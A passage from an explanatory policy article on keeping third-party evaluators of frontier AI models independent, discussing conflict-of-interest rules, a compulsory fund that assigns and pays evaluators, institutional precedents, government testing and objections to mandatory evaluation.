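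Brundage and colleagues don't say how long a cooling-off period should last. If a long period would exclude too many specialists, they would let recent lab employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could then lead in name only while a subcontractor did all the real work. One remedy is to make lead auditors sign their findings, which Illinois already requires and which has improved results in financial auditing.

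Rules on owning shares can be hard to follow, even for people who want to comply. Former lab employees may struggle to sell shares in a private company at short notice, and anyone with a stock market fund may indirectly own part of a lab. Brundage and colleagues propose adapting the existing rules on auditors' investments to these cases.

According to Tech Policy Press, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of public companies from selling those companies certain other services. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar ban on an IVO selling advice or repairs to a company it evaluates.

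That rule could exclude Accenture from evaluating Anthropic, depending on whether their joint business group counts as advice. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law is looser. It defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial interest in the developer, and requires the individuals who conduct the review to be free of major conflicts, as quoted in *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Accenture could argue that it meets this definition if it picks reviewers who don't work on the joint business, however much the firm earns from Claude.

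### A fund that picks and pays the evaluator

Illinois and California restrict a lab's payments to its evaluator but don't end them. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other ways of paying evaluators by the end of 2026, before the industry grew much larger. They suggest several possible payers, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They recommend none outright, because there is little evidence about which would work best, but they think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. An insurer has a reason to want an accurate report because it loses money if it underestimates a risk.

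In 2025 Tech Policy Press published a plan for each lab to put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, about $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators and rotate them after a set period. But the plan depends on labs agreeing to contribute, so a lab that disliked the findings could stop paying.

Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory. One body would decide which IVOs qualify and review their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees and assign and pay the IVOs. Neither companies nor IVOs would help govern the administrator, and a publicly accountable authority would approve its budget.

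Suppose legislators create a $100 million fund of this kind and charge every developer 0.1% of its revenue.

| Developer | Revenue | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | $40 billion | $40 million |
| Lab B | $30 billion | $30 million |
| Lab C | $15 billion | $15 million |
| Five mid-sized companies | $2.8 billion each | $2.8 million each |
| Twenty small developers | $50 million each | $50,000 each |

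A real scheme could also charge companies more if they have many models, frequent changes or products that are hard to assess. Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing the money among five accounts, though the amounts here are invented. Of the $100 million, the administrator might put $60 million into evaluations, $15 million into a protected reserve, $12 million into shared methods and helping new evaluators get started, $10 million into administration and oversight, and $3 million into public reporting.

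The main account would pay for 20 evaluations a year at $3 million each. When Lab A has a new model ready, qualified evaluators submit plans stating what they would test, what access they need and what the work would cost. The administrator's committee rejects a $2 million bid because the bidder couldn't keep the model secure. It gives the work to an evaluator that bid $3 million and hasn't assessed Lab A recently. Lab A can object if it documents a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but not because the evaluator has a reputation for harsh reports. The evaluator receives its money in stages as it gathers evidence and delivers the report, whatever the report concludes.

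If a finding needs checking, the reserve can pay for another evaluator to repeat the work, and neither Lab A nor the first evaluator can veto this. Repeating a fifth of the 20 evaluations at full cost, the same share as in the Gujarat experiment, would use $12 million of the reserve.

In the earlier example, a lenient report gained an evaluator $1.75 million in expected future business. If the administrator, rather than the lab, chooses the evaluator for each job, that gain falls to roughly zero, and even a small risk of exposure makes honesty the better choice. Evaluators would then want to please the administrator, since it might provide all their income. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore base future assignments partly on reviews of the quality of an evaluator's past work.

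The fund alone would not give evaluators access to the model, which Lab A would still control. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority to make binding decisions on access. Apollo had no such authority in its dispute with OpenAI. If evidence were still missing, the evaluator could formally report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a lab couldn't pass by withholding records.

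### How much do the precedents prove?

The fund's design draws on several existing institutions, each of which does only part of what Kalkar and colleagues want. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, collects a compulsory fee from those companies and can take legal action if they don't pay. The fee pays for oversight, while the companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The board is therefore a good precedent for collecting the money but not for assigning evaluators.

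Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. The agency decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell, and the companies can't take their fees to a different regulator. But companies still pay for many of the clinical trials the agency reviews, and such trials tend to favour the sponsor's product. A similar fee for reviewing AI evaluations would leave the same weakness if labs still commissioned the evaluations.

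Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what users may post, through an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million to cover six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must consent before a contract ends early, so Meta can't dismiss a member on its own over an unwelcome ruling. But the board relies on Meta to refill the trust. Evaluators with a similar arrangement would have much less protection as the money ran out.

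The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Committees independent of these sponsors evaluate its research. This arrangement is closer to the proposed fund, but the institute produces research and doesn't decide whether a particular company has met a standard.

The Gujarat experiment remains the best evidence for combining central payment, assigned auditors and repeat checks, but it supports the fund's incentives more than the fund's ability to judge a frontier model.

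### Could governments do the testing themselves?

Governments could test models with their own staff instead of hiring private evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so its budget is comparable to the hypothetical fund's. Its staff don't need to win contracts from labs, but they still depend on labs for access to models.

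Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk. Such legal powers would help because a lab would probably think harder before refusing to give information to a government that could stop it from selling its model.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that even the oversight body may belong outside government because of political changes, funding restrictions and government salary caps. They would bar that body from running evaluations so that it doesn't judge its own work. Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Government testers have a clearer advantage when a risk involves classified information, and they could recheck a sample of private evaluations.

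Public ownership works better for software. Anyone can use AISI's Inspect, so a small evaluator doesn't have to build its own tools or depend on a lab for them. If AISI stopped maintaining Inspect, other programmers could copy the code and maintain it themselves. Unlike OpenAI, which agreed to buy Promptfoo, AISI sells no models, so it has no commercial reason to neglect tests that a lab does badly on.

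Evaluators who use free software such as Inspect still need model access and computing power. The $12 million for shared methods in the example could pay for more public tools and test materials. One possible recipient is a project at Virginia State University that provides shared testing infrastructure. Two of Kalkar's co-authors organise that project, so they would have to stay out of decisions about those grants.

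### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Compulsory evaluation could create more work than the field can handle. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's requirements to limit the choice of auditors significantly at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. If each of the 20 evaluations in the example took ten people six months, the fund would need the equivalent of 100 full-time staff for a year. Excluding anyone who recently worked at a lab would make evaluators even harder to find.

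Illinois's 2028 start date gives evaluators some time to hire, and a slow start seems better than letting unqualified firms issue reassuring reports to meet a deadline. Kalkar and colleagues would also let specialists form a consortium, with one organisation responsible for the result.

Labs and established evaluators would also have reason to try to influence a central fund. Labs A, B and C, which would supply 85% of the money in the example, couldn't withhold their fees, but they could lobby the authority that approves the budget to lower those fees. Established evaluators could press for rules that keep out newcomers. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms and recusal rules for the committee that assigns the work, and an annual outside audit of the fund. These measures would make capture harder to hide, but they couldn't stop a legislature from weakening the scheme.

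Labs could also accept independent evaluators while limiting what happens after a bad report. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic offered Congress suggests government action only if an evaluation finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". Even a completely independent evaluator could have little effect under such a law, because it would rarely be able to show that a disaster was imminent.

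Each additional evaluator increases the risk of leaks. Illinois therefore lets labs require auditors to work on site and bar them from taking notes or removing copies. But California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, so an auditor might struggle to satisfy both states with a single audit. A neutral archive could hold the evidence under seal. Secure computing environments might eventually reduce the need to share secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined has tested one with Anthropic and AISI, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

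Small developers may find staff time a bigger burden than the fee. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a start-up unable to manage even a basic audit might not launch its product. Exempting all twenty small developers would cost the hypothetical fund only $1 million, which the other developers could replace by paying about 0.101% of revenue instead of 0.1%. Legislators could therefore include only the small developers whose products pose a serious risk.

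Separate state schemes could add to the cost. BSA, a software trade group, opposed SB 813 partly because it wanted California to build on national and international accreditation. The final law partly addresses this concern by directing the agency to accept substantially similar audits where practicable. Illinois can also treat compliance with an equivalent federal standard as compliance with its own law.

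The Illinois law illustrates Kalkar and colleagues' complaint that everyday harm is neglected. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A hiring system that wrongly rejected 100,000 applicants would not meet this definition. Such systems can also be hard to investigate. When Michigan's auditor general requested data about an algorithmic system from the state's unemployment agency, the agency, which depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, failed to provide complete and timely information.

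There is still a case for starting with frontier models, because other regulators already deal with hiring and public benefits, while few organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. But evaluations of everyday uses may be much cheaper. If one cost $150,000, 20 of them would cost as much as a single $3 million frontier evaluation. They would also need different people, such as employment lawyers and teachers. Kalkar and colleagues want businesses that use AI to contribute to the fund as it expands, and legislators could reserve those fees for testing the systems these businesses use.
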